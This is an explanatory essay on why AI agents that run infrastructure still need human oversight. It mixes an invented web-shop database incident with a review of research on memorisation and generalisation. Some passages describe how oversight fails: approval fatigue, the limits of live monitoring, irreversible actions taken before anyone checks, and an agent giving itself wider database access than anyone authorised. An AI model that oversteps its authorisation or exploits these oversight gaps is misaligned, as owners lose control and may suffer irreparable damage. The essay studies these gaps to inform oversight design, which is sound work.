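# Why AI systems still need human supervision: known solutions, novel problems and reliability

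## The claim and the ideas it uses

Human supervision of an AI system means that a person approves, watches, checks or takes over the system's work and can change the outcome. Many organisations that use AI systems for real work, from writing software to keeping websites running, still keep a person in one of those roles. A common explanation is that AI systems retrieve solutions people have already found and fail when a problem is new. That explanation combines several claims about the systems, the work and the supervisors.

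In an invented example, a web shop keeps its products and orders in one database, which accepts at most 100 simultaneous connections, a limit somebody chose when the shop was small. One busy Friday evening, the connections run out. Requests queue, pages that used to load in half a second take ten, and the logs fill with "too many connections" errors. Engineers have seen this fault for decades and have described it and its fix in manuals and forum posts. An AI agent on duty could read the log, recognize the fault, raise the limit and confirm that loading times drop.

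A week later the shop slows down again and the logs show the same error, but this time the limit is fine. On Tuesday the pricing team made all stored copies of prices expire together once a minute, so that discounts would show promptly. On Wednesday the payments team, which had no reason to consult the pricing team, set its software to retry immediately whenever the database answers late. Each change is harmless alone, but together they overload the database through an interaction nobody has ever recorded. Every minute a burst of price lookups delays the payments, the payment software retries, and the retries lengthen the delay.

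The agent might repeat last week's fix, which would make the slowdown worse by letting more requests into an overloaded database. It might find the cause by listing the week's changes, comparing their timing with the slowdowns and undoing one of them as a test. Or it might stop and call an engineer. Whether the shop needs a person watching depends on how often a current system would take each of these courses. Both slowdowns are incidents, events in which a live service fails or degrades and somebody must restore it.

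### How developers make a current system

The core of such a system is a model, a neural network made of many simple processing units. The connections between these units have adjustable strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model receives billions or trillions of examples. For a language model, these are mostly stretches of text, and the model has to predict what comes next. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with broad knowledge, which presumably includes many accounts of exhausted database connections.

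The next stage is post-training. Its most important method here is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. For mathematics and program code, software can often assign the reward because it can check the answer. A procedure that decides whether a proposed solution is correct is called a verifier. Examples include a proof checker and a test that loads a page of the running web shop and measures the delay. With a verifier, a model can practise at enormous scale without a person grading each attempt. But many kinds of work have no verifier. An engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked on getting Claude to design web pages and to build complete applications, and described the design work as a matter of subjective taste and the application work as one of verifiable correctness.

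Reinforcement learning has also taught many current models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Writing out these steps takes more computation each time a model is used, but lets it solve harder problems by breaking them into parts.

A model's training distribution is the range of examples it learned from, including text and practice tasks, and how often each kind appears. A fault that thousands of people have written about therefore counts differently from one that appears twice. A problem is out-of-distribution when it differs from the training distribution in some stated respect, such as its length, the skills it combines or the method it requires. It matters which respect is meant, because a problem can be new in one way and familiar in others. In the web shop's second slowdown, simultaneous expiry and hasty retries are both familiar problems, and only their combination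 is new. Outsiders can rarely tell from the training data whether a problem is out-of-distribution, because developers disclose little about that data. Specially designed tests are needed to tell whether a model worked out a solution or recalled it.

Once a model is in use, its weights usually stay fixed. Developers may release an updated version or connect the model to a database of recent facts, but an agent that fixed a slowdown on Friday has no record of it in its weights a week later. Any memory of it has to come from the software around the model.

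### Agents and harnesses

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, to act in steps rather than only answering. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses much the same definition, though it notes that there is no agreed one. The harness is the software that makes these steps possible by giving the model its tools, memory and instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it "scaffolding".

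At each step the harness sends the model its instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model produces text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as a command to display the last 200 lines of a log. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that stores the full record outside both the model and the harness, so that work can resume after a crash. In that design, the model can also write notes to files for later sessions. With such notes, the web shop's agent could begin the second incident with an account of the first, which might help it or might lead it to the wrong fix.

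An agent can therefore fail because of its model or its harness. Without access to the list of the week's changes, the agent has little chance of tracing the second slowdown, however capable its model is. Harnesses also rely on guesses about what a model cannot do, and those guesses go out of date. Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit of text it could handle at once, so the company added resets to the harness to compensate. When it ran the same harness with the later Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer did this and the resets were unnecessary.

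### Four forms of human supervision

Human supervision, or "human oversight" in much of the literature, usually refers to people overseeing a system while it runs, as *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) puts it. The supervisor also needs authority. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a natural person who typically has the power to influence the system's operations or effects. "Supervised learning" is a separate technical term for training a model on examples paired with the right answers. People may write those answers, and may rate outputs during reinforcement learning, but they do this before the system is in use.

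With **approval before an action**, the agent pauses, the harness shows a person what the agent proposes and why, and the work resumes according to the person's decision. Every pause delays the agent, and the person can't start a long job and leave. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, which is to hold back only the steps that depend on the disputed action. The demand on the person's attention is harder to reduce. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked for approval by default before each command or change to a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of security decisions at "dozens or hundreds" a day. People who face that many prompts stop reading them closely, a tendency that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research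 Priorities* (2026) states that approving each action becomes impossible in long chains, and recommends reserving human decisions for set points chosen by risk and reversibility. Anthropic has since made an automated check the default on many of its plans, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would include changes to the web shop's database.

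In **live monitoring**, the agent proceeds without asking, and a person follows along and can interrupt. The person has to keep watching for as long as the agent runs. Anthropic found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced software developers in the summer of 2025, most of them at one large technology company, and found that they rarely watched their agents live. Instead, they glanced at the logs or took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. Stepping in does not always work. One developer found that a correction halfway through did not bring the agent back on track, so the job had to start again with new instructions.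 Agents can also act faster than anyone can follow. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that paying for effective oversight can defeat the purpose of using an agent.

**Checking afterwards** means that the person reads the logs, the changed files or the finished product at a time of their own choosing. It is the easiest form of supervision to schedule, and the developers in those interviews talked about it most. It is slow, because the reviewer has to understand something another party made. When the reviewer finds a mistake and sends the product back, they have to read all of it again, since the agent may have altered other parts. Two of the developers made this complaint to Dhanorkar and colleagues. Some damage also cannot be repaired by the time anyone looks, for example if the agent deleted orders that nobody had copied. When an agent does something irreversible before it asks, *From Language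 Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control".

**Taking over on escalation.** Escalation means that the AI system hands a case to a person instead of acting on it. The conditions for this can be set in advance, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) lists tripwires, uncertainty thresholds and triggered hand-offs among them. Meta has tested such an arrangement for its assistant Muse, according to Reuters reporting recounted in Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*. When Muse cannot complete a telephone call to a business, a human contractor makes the call. Escalation takes almost no human attention while all goes well, but somebody has to be available, which at a web shop means nights and weekends. That person arrives in the middle of a problem and must first reconstruct what the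 agent has done. The saving in attention also depends on the hand-off happening when it should.

### The argument in four premises

People who make the claim tend to state only parts of it. In *AI Agents Still Need Human Judgment*, Smith (2026) gives the example of a customer who requests a refund outside the normal period but was promised an exception. An agent can easily retrieve the policy, Smith says, but honouring the promise takes judgement. Taccolini, writing about industrial control rooms, grants that OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, is good at patterns it has seen before, but doubts that it can handle several interacting rules. Taccolini adds that it persists in its errors, whereas skilled people detect their own. According to the expert review quoted above, most experts agreed that AI could not solve problems in mathematics and science that need "novel insight". The review's evidence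 stops before December 2025, so it does not cover the mathematical results of 2026, which count against that judgement.

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems do worse as problems move away from their training distribution.
2. Real infrastructure keeps producing such problems.
3. AI systems do not reliably notice when they are out of their depth.
4. Human supervisors do notice, and can cope.

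People must therefore approve, monitor or check the work of AI systems that run real infrastructure, even when the systems have reported no problem.

Some made-up numbers show how the premises work together. Suppose the web shop has 200 incidents a year, of which 20 are unfamiliar. The agent cannot solve half of the unfamiliar ones, which makes ten. In four of the ten it calls an engineer, and in the other six it presses on with a wrong cure. A supervising engineer catches and repairs three of those six. The yearly benefit of watching for trouble with novelty is then

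200 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3 incidents.

If the shop never met an unfamiliar problem, the second factor would be zero and supervision would have no benefit, however badly the agent handled novelty. If the agent called for help whenever it couldn't solve a problem, the fourth factor would be zero. The shop would still need an engineer on call for all ten cases, but nobody would have to watch the agent, so the conclusion has to be stronger than that people must be available. If engineers did no better than the agent on these problems, the last factor would be zero, and supervision would add wages and delay without fixing any failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the general point that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight.

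The premise about distance from the training distribution compares the agent's failure rates on familiar and unfamiliar incidents. Suppose the agent fails on one familiar incident in twenty. If it did no worse on unfamiliar ones, it would fail on one of them a year instead of ten, and novelty would explain hardly any of the need for supervision. At the same rate, the 180 familiar incidents produce nine failures a year, nearly as many as the ten on unfamiliar incidents. An engineer who found the agent's work wrong would therefore be about as likely to be looking at an old problem as a new one.

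The claim makes a further assumption by referring to "systems", which include the agent's harness as well as the model. The harness can have its own alarms, such as a rule that reverses a change if pages load more slowly afterwards. If such a rule caught the six wrong cures, it would not matter whether the model had noticed anything. The third premise therefore has to hold for the model and harness together, and the conclusion also assumes that no automatic check can do the supervisor's job for less money.

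Other explanations of human supervision need none of this. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability, which leaves room for reasons to supervise even a very capable agent. There are four main rivals:

- Unreliability on familiar work: a system that usually succeeds at a task still fails at it now and then, and on a busy service even rare failures can justify a check.
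- Goals that are hard to check: where no verifier exists, somebody has to judge whether the result is what people wanted.
- Actions beyond what anyone authorised: an agent may solve the problem by a route its owner never allowed, for example by giving itself wider access to the database.
- Legal accountability: a law or contract may require a person to oversee a decision and answer for it, as the European Union's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems, however well the system performs.

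## Recalling a solution and working one out

The claim that AI systems retrieve known solutions covers several abilities. A model may repeat the answer to a famous riddle, or it may solve an equation with numbers nobody has ever printed. Both rely on training, but the model could retrieve only the riddle's answer from it. Solutions fall roughly into four grades, according to how much of each existed beforehand.

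1. Repeating a stored answer. Asked for seven times eight, a model produces 56 because that line appears countless times in its training data. The word recall, as used here, covers this grade only. It includes copying a solution from a source the model has searched.
2. Applying a stored method to new values. The product of two particular ten-digit numbers is probably in no book, but long multiplication is in thousands of them.
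3. Recombination, which means joining known facts or techniques in an arrangement not seen before. The web shop's second slowdown calls for this, because two familiar faults combined to cause it.
4. Finding a new method. Until 1960, every known way of multiplying long numbers took about four times the work when the numbers doubled in length. Then Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in Moscow, found a faster one.

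All but the first count as generalisation, which is success on problems that were not in the training data. Running a web shop rarely requires a new method. Most incidents need a stored method applied with the shop's own values, and the unfamiliar ones mostly need recombination. A system that could only recall solutions could not choose a sensible connection limit for this shop. So the claim about retrieval is a good reason for supervision only if current systems are weak at recombination or at applying methods they already have.

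### Why the grades blur

It is hard to say whether Karatsuba's method is new or a recombination of known steps. To multiply 23 by 41, the school method needs four small products. Karatsuba's needs three: 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 1 = 3, and the product of the digit sums, (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25. Subtracting 8 and 3 from 25 leaves 14, and 800 + 140 + 3 gives 943. Saving one product in four adds up quickly when the numbers are long. Every step is school algebra, so a strict judge could call the method a recombination. Mathematicians call it new because nobody had noticed that arranging the steps this way saves work. Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the leading mathematicians of the twentieth century, had conjectured that no such saving was possible.

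In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, the mathematician Terence Tao spoke of "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe this as a spectrum. At one end, the solution is already in the literature, and therefore in the training data, and the model reproduces it. People who test AI systems usually mean only this by contamination. Towards the other end, the solution applies or recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. Solutions to open problems often do that, and Adamczewski and Bloom add that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. It can take experts a long time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work. Criticising an AI system for only recombining known techniques is therefore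 weak, since much of what mathematicians publish does the same.

Placing a solution on the spectrum also requires knowing the literature, as a mistaken announcement in October 2025 showed. Paul Erdős left behind many hundreds of mathematical problems, and Thomas Bloom, one of the two authors just quoted, runs a website that lists them and marks which are open. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom objected that this badly misrepresented what had happened, and Weil deleted the post. On Bloom's site, "open" meant that he personally knew of no paper that solved the problem. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers he had missed.

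GPT-5 recalled those solutions from papers it found by searching, rather than from its weights. This was useful because the person who maintained the list had not known of the papers. But a reader who saw only a problem marked "open" and a correct proof could not have told whether GPT-5 had found the proof or worked it out. AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that no paper had settled, so the October episode does not show that all their solutions are recalled.

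### Changing a familiar problem

A tester can detect a system that only repeats stored answers by changing a well-known problem so that the stored answer becomes wrong. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues did this with eleven kinds of task in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). In one of them, GPT-4 and other models of the time added two-digit numbers in base 9, where 27 + 62 makes 100. The procedure is ordinary addition, except that the carry comes at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 was nearly perfect in base 10 and much worse in base 9, though still well above guessing. The drop suggests that it had not fully learned the procedure, since the change would then have barely affected it, but it still did better than a model with only stored sums would be expected to do.

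A year later, in *GSM-Symbolic*, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 questions from a popular set of school word problems into templates and used them to generate versions with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on these versions, although GPT-4o's accuracy hardly fell. Adding an irrelevant remark had a larger effect, for example that five of the kiwis picked were smaller than average. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, often because models used the remark in their calculations, for instance by subtracting the five small kiwis. Even o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, lost about 17 percentage points.

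Those models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same effect. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed to explain it. Each model answered every item ten times. On average, the models got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered versions. In about nine out of ten wrong answers to the altered versions, the model had supplied an unnecessary trick. A hundred adults, answering six items each, did better on the altered versions, getting 80.5% of them right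 compared with 50.5% of the originals.

Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorized the riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word, which is hard to do without having stored the text. For each standard deviation increase in how closely a model recited a riddle, its odds of solving the original rose by 43% and its odds of solving the altered twin fell by 24%. This is the study's best evidence that stored answers interfered with solving the altered riddles.

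Even so, a model that has memorized an answer won't necessarily use it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each recite 43% of the riddles almost verbatim. On the altered versions, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98.8% to 30.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 97.8% to 91.1%. These scores are for quick answers, because all nine models ran without extended reasoning and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. An agent investigating an incident can usually take longer, but it may still apply a remembered solution when a new fault produces a familiar error message, as in the web shop's second slowdown.

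### Building problems no textbook contains

A tester can also write problems that should not be in the training data. Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Memorization* with finite automata, which are among the simplest machines that computer science students learn to design. An automaton reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. A typical exercise asks for an automaton that accepts exactly those strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last letter is a. The automaton cannot reread earlier letters, so its states have to keep track of the last three.

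GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast answered all 50 factual questions about automata correctly. They also built a correct machine for 84% to 90% of 90 exercises from textbooks and course websites. Shelat and colleagues then gave them 180 new problems. The researchers wrote 60 of these by hand, combining conditions that seldom appear together, and checked that textbooks, popular online collections and the first 100 search results did not contain them. One required a machine that accepts only strings whose fourth-to-last letter is a and in which the pair bb never comes before an a. For the other 120, a program generated a random machine and derived a formula for the strings it accepts, which was used as the question. Scores fell to 59% for Grok, 29% for Gemini and 21% for GPT-5.1. All three models had solved an earlier exercise with a condition on the third-to-last letter, but none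 solved the new problem that moved the condition to the fourth-to-last letter and added the rule about bb.

The new problems were also harder, which may explain some of what looks like a failure of recombination. Shelat and colleagues rated 41% of them as hard. For the generated problems, that meant deeply nested formulas and machines with 13 or more states, while the textbook exercises followed standard patterns. Their published script also limits each answer to 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which leaves little space to work out a large machine and then write it down.

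The researchers' follow-up gives some indication of how much the problems' difficulty mattered. When a model got a problem wrong, they showed it strings that its machine had handled incorrectly, then told it which stage of the work had gone wrong, and finally named the exact error. With these hints, the models eventually corrected all their failures on the easy problems, but between 39% and 54% of their failures on the hard ones remained. Neither the easy nor the hard problems appeared in textbooks, so novelty cannot explain that difference. Gemini's score on the new problems also rose from 29% to 54% when the prompt led it through four standard construction methods. Some of that gain may come from having four attempts instead of one, but a model with only stored answers would have gained little from either the methods or the extra attempts.

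Chess allows a finer comparison, because a tester can estimate how familiar a position is without seeing the training data. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, prepared three groups of 500 positions. The most familiar group contained opening positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the middle group, a program played ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and kept only positions that were not in the database. For the least familiar group, it placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random.

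The rules for legal moves are the same in all three groups. A player who has learned them may choose poor moves in a strange position, but should not start making illegal ones. But with reasoning at its lowest available setting, the models' share of illegal moves rose as follows.

| Model | Familiar openings | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
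| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning all made illegal moves in at least 70% of the scattered positions. More reasoning helped GPT-5 a great deal, but it still chose an illegal move in more than 10% of them, despite writing about 17,000 tokens per position. Checking whether a move is legal only requires applying a known method to new values, but the models made mistakes when those values were strange enough. This is more worrying for the web shop than a failure to invent something would be, because much of the work on an incident is applying known rules to an unfamiliar situation.

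Part of the effect may come from the test setup. The models received each position as a compact line of letters and digits, without a picture of the board. In the scattered positions, 200 of Claude's 500 answers also hit a limit on output length. Excluding those lowers its share of illegal moves from 72% to 54%. Pleiss and colleagues did not test human players on the same positions. They cite an experiment in which players who saw letters instead of the usual piece symbols were slower but still erred less than 1% of the time, though on a much simpler task.

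They rightly put less weight on the quality of the legal moves, because the groups evidently differ in difficulty as well as in familiarity. Even Leela Chess Zero, a specialist chess program that never made an illegal move, lost an average of 0.04 to 0.54 pawns per move, depending on the group.

### Solving a problem without finding the published answer

Unlike riddles and chess positions, which have known right answers or fixed rules, research problems often have several workable solutions, so researchers can test whether a model reaches the published one. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,214 papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. A language model rewrote each abstract as a problem statement that left out the solution. Another model then proposed a method without looking anything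 up, and revised it in response to criticism.

Mishra and colleagues measured how often a judge considered the model's proposal feasible and complete (the success rate) and how often such a proposal also matched the published method (the rediscovery rate). In the best set-up, the success rate was 74% and the rediscovery rate was 19%, so in more than half of all cases the model made an apparently workable proposal that differed from the published method. This is evidence against the idea that it was reciting the papers.

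The two scores still do not cleanly separate recall from the other grades. A model that matches the published method may have derived it independently. One problem was to design a memory system for hierarchical data, and two models proposed the published idea of moving a known type of memory network into curved, hyperbolic space. Training data could explain the match, as some of the papers may have been public before the models' training ended, but so could sound reasoning from the same starting point. A proposal that differs from the published one may still come straight from another paper. For several problems the models proposed standard methods, applying a stored method to a new case.

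The failures are more informative. One paper made AI agents faster with speculative execution, an idea from processor design in which a processor starts a likely next step before it knows whether that step is needed. The models instead suggested storing earlier results for reuse and compiling the code to run faster, which are sensible measures but not the published idea. Mishra and colleagues conclude that models do well within familiar groups of methods and poorly when the solution has to come from another field. If they are right, how well models recombine known ideas depends on how far apart those ideas are.

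These results are for written proposals that nobody built or ran, and the judge in the large test was a language model. Twenty researchers also compared proposals with published solutions for newer papers, without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they thought the model's proposal solved the problem better in 73.5% of comparisons. But they did not agree with one another very well, and a written plan can look better than it would perform.

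### What a failure on an altered problem shows

Failing when a problem changes does not by itself show that an AI system had only been recalling a solution, though people who cite these studies often infer that it does. This is easiest to see in humans. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins described experiments in which people measured out water with three jars. After several problems with the same solution (fill the second jar, then pour off the first jar once and the third twice), they received jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and had to measure 20. Most used 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 and missed the simpler 23 − 3. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the usual formula fails but 28 − 3 works, and many people found no solution.

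These people could clearly subtract 3 from 28, but a habit kept them from trying it. Claude Opus 4.6 can presumably count from Sunday to Monday too, so its answers to the altered riddles are better evidence of which approach it tries first than of what it can work out.

Altered problems can also differ from the originals in ways other than familiarity. The new automata were often larger, and the scattered chess positions were probably harder to play well. Some altered riddles were ambiguous. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per item but found that several items allowed others, so they based their main figures on more generous marking. A question worded like a riddle and ending in "How is this possible?" also implies that there is something to explain, and a reader who knows the original might take the altered version for a misprint.

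They discuss a related objection, that expecting a trick is reasonable when nearly every such question in the training data has one. They reply that a model should still check whether this question does. This doesn't settle how models work, since a model that guesses well and one that only recites would make the same mistake. But it is a good reason for caution, because an agent that wrongly assumes the usual cause of a database error does the same damage whether or not the assumption was reasonable.

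Finally, a score depends on the test conditions. GPT-5 made far fewer illegal chess moves when it could reason for longer with the same weights, so those weights must have contained more of the rules than its quick answers showed. The newest models in the riddle and chess studies date from early 2026, so the exact percentages will not hold for successors such as GPT-6 Astra.

The studies do support the weaker conclusion that stored answers raise scores on well-known problems and can keep a model from using a method it is able to apply. The recitation test is good evidence for both effects. A model's results on famous problems, or on last year's incidents, therefore overstate how well it will do on new ones. Success on an altered problem needs equally careful interpretation, because a model can often solve it by applying a stored method to new values.

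### Stored answers and stored methods

A model's behaviour alone leaves some doubt about what it has stored. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues looked at the training data instead. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For each of five million pretraining documents, they estimated how much training on it had affected each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

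For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only about 7% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Documents that influenced the response to one slope question also tended to influence responses to other slope questions with different numbers, and many of them showed how to do the calculation in formulas or code. The models therefore relied on documents containing the answer for factual questions, and on documents containing the method for slope questions.

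Five million documents are a small sample of the models' training data, so the mathematical answers could have been in documents that the team did not examine. But the same is true of the factual answers, and those did appear in the sample. The estimates are approximate, both models are small by current standards, and a single well-known procedure was enough to answer each mathematical question. The study is therefore good evidence that models learn methods as well as answers, but it does not show how well they combine methods that never appeared together in their training data.

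## How far learning reaches beyond the training data

A model that has learned a method still has to apply it to problems unlike those it learned from. Learning theory gives a firm guarantee for new problems from the same distribution as its training data, but almost none for any others.

### A good average can hide a gap

Call the training distribution P, and call the distribution of problems that a system meets in use Q. Each gives every possible problem x a probability. The loss on a problem measures how bad the system's answer is, and in the simplest case it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected loss is the average over all problems, weighted by how often each one comes up:

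L(P) = sum over all x of P(x) × loss(x)

L(Q) = sum over all x of Q(x) × loss(x)

With this simple loss, L(P) and L(Q) are both failure rates. Training lowers L(P), as estimated from a finite set of examples, but the system's users care about L(Q).

Suppose that unfamiliar incidents make up 10% of those the agent faces in the hypothetical web shop, but only 0.1% of those it learned from. The agent fails on 5% of familiar incidents, so its overall failure rate depends on how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

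| Failure rate on unfamiliar incidents | L(P), in training | L(Q), in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.995% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 5.045% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 5.095% | 14.5% |

An agent that fails on every unfamiliar incident performs almost as well in training as one that solves them all, but in the shop it fails more than three times as often. A test of 1,000 incidents drawn from P would contain about one unfamiliar incident, so its results could not distinguish the two agents.

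A model's error rate on a new distribution of problems, Q, is at most M times its error rate on the training distribution, P, where M is the largest value of Q(x)/P(x). If M is 0.1/0.001, or 100, and the error rate on P is 5%, the bound is 500%, which rules nothing out because an error rate can't exceed 100%. If Q contains problems that P never produces, M is infinite.

More training data from P does not help much with this. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard guarantee for a learner that picks the shortest rule that fits all n independent examples it has seen. If that rule takes b bits to write down, then with 95% confidence its failure rate on new problems from the same distribution is at most (b × ln 2 + ln 20)/n. For 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, that is 0.7%. The guarantee does not extend to Q, because two rules can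 both fit every example, and so have low failure rates under P, but give different answers elsewhere.

So far, only the frequencies of the problems have changed. Statisticians call this covariate shift, or a shift in inputs. The altered riddles and scattered chess positions were examples, since logic and the rules of chess stayed the same. When the rule itself changes, which is often called concept shift, the same input needs a different answer. Suppose the web shop moves its database to a server with little memory. The log still fills with "too many connections" errors, but raising the limit now crashes the server. If the agent used to respond correctly 95% of the time and keeps responding in the same way, it is now wrong at least 95% of the time, and more training on old incidents would only reinforce the wrong response.

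The kind of shift depends on what the agent can see. If the harness shows it how much memory the server has, the agent can follow the same rule on both servers and raise the limit only if there is memory to spare. The move then becomes a shift in inputs, which may still be hard to handle, but the agent has the information it needs.

### Distance from a training set that covers the web

The term "out-of-distribution" is easy to apply to a model trained on a known list of examples, but much harder to apply to one trained on much of the public web. Strictly speaking, every use of such a model is out-of-distribution, because no web shop has incidents in the same proportions as people write about them online. But if the term covers only problems unlike anything in the training data, it applies to hardly any, because somebody has posted something similar to most problems.

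Holding some material back from training only partly solves the problem of measuring generalisation. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, point out that a model tested on "run" may have learned from "walk", which it represents similarly. Tests in ordinary language can therefore make a model seem to generalise better than it does.

What helps is to say in which respect a problem is new, and four respects matter most here:

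- New setting: a familiar fault occurs in a shop whose software and data the agent has never seen.
- Greater length: the agent has traced such faults in five steps, but this one takes forty.
- New combination: two familiar faults interact, as in the second slowdown.
- New strategy: the fault leaves no trace in the logs, so the agent has to stop reading them and try something else, such as replaying recorded traffic on a copy of the shop.

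### Unseen maps and longer routes

Tong and colleagues separated the first two by training language models from scratch in a small artificial world where they controlled all the training data. The models had to find shortest routes on grid maps with some connections blocked. They first read random walks on all the maps, including those used in the final test, which let them learn which points were neighbours. They then trained on shortest routes from one map of 2,000 points. Each question gave a start and an end, and the model had to answer at once with a string of compass directions.

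The models succeeded more than 90% of the time on maps left out of their shortest-route training, provided the routes were no longer than those in training. They could not have recalled these answers, because that training included none of the start and end points. *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*, which appears to be an earlier version of the study, compares this to a person who learns to find short routes in New York and then does the same with a map of Paris.

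Even on the training map, the success rate fell to 77.4% for routes of 21 to 30 steps, which were longer than those in training, and to 53.0% for routes of 31 to 40 steps. One possible reason is that a longer route has more places to go wrong. To check this, Tong and colleagues cut each long route into two halves that were within the training length and tested the halves separately.

| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
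|---|---|---|
| Both halves solved | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route solved, if both halves were | 81.1% | 58.9% |
| Whole route solved | 77.4% | 53.0% |

The halves became only slightly harder. If the second row had stayed at 81.1%, about 71% of the longest routes would have succeeded instead of 53%. Most of the decline therefore came from failures to join pieces that the model could solve separately.

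Adding very few examples repaired much of this. On test routes of 30 steps, success rose to nearly 90% when routes of 32 and 34 steps were added as about 1% of the training data. Adding far more routes of 22 and 24 steps helped little, and adding routes of 80 steps made results worse. Letting the model try ten times and keeping the shortest answer raised the scores but did not stop the decline. For transfer to unseen maps, variety in the questions mattered most. With the same small amount of training data, success was 94% with many questions and one route each, compared with 82% with fewer questions and 32 routes each.

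These models had eight layers, far fewer than a commercial system, and could not reason before answering, so the percentages don't apply to current agents. But *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) had already described the difficulty with longer problems. It noted that long problems are scarce in many fields, so models would ideally learn to solve them from short ones, and that larger models alone had not achieved this. How well a method extends to longer problems also depends on the task. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), models handled longer versions of a puzzle better when its solution repeats a pattern, as in the Tower of Hanoi, than when it needs a chain of separate calculations.

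Transfer to new settings also occurs in ordinary language. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained two models of about 8 billion weights on worked solutions to abstract puzzles, then tested them on detective stories, factual claims and similar material. Scores rose by up to 14.6 percentage points. Practice in deduction, which applies given rules, often helped with the other kinds of puzzle, while practice in abduction, which looks for the likeliest explanation of an observation, transferred worst. This is a drawback for the web shop, because diagnosing an incident is mostly abduction.

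### Harder versions, combined skills and new strategies

Researchers can also test length, combination and strategy separately in mathematics. For *OMEGA* (2025), Sun, Hu and colleagues wrote 40 templates that a program uses to generate problems at chosen levels of complexity. For each experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems, then tested it on problems that differed from these in one planned respect.

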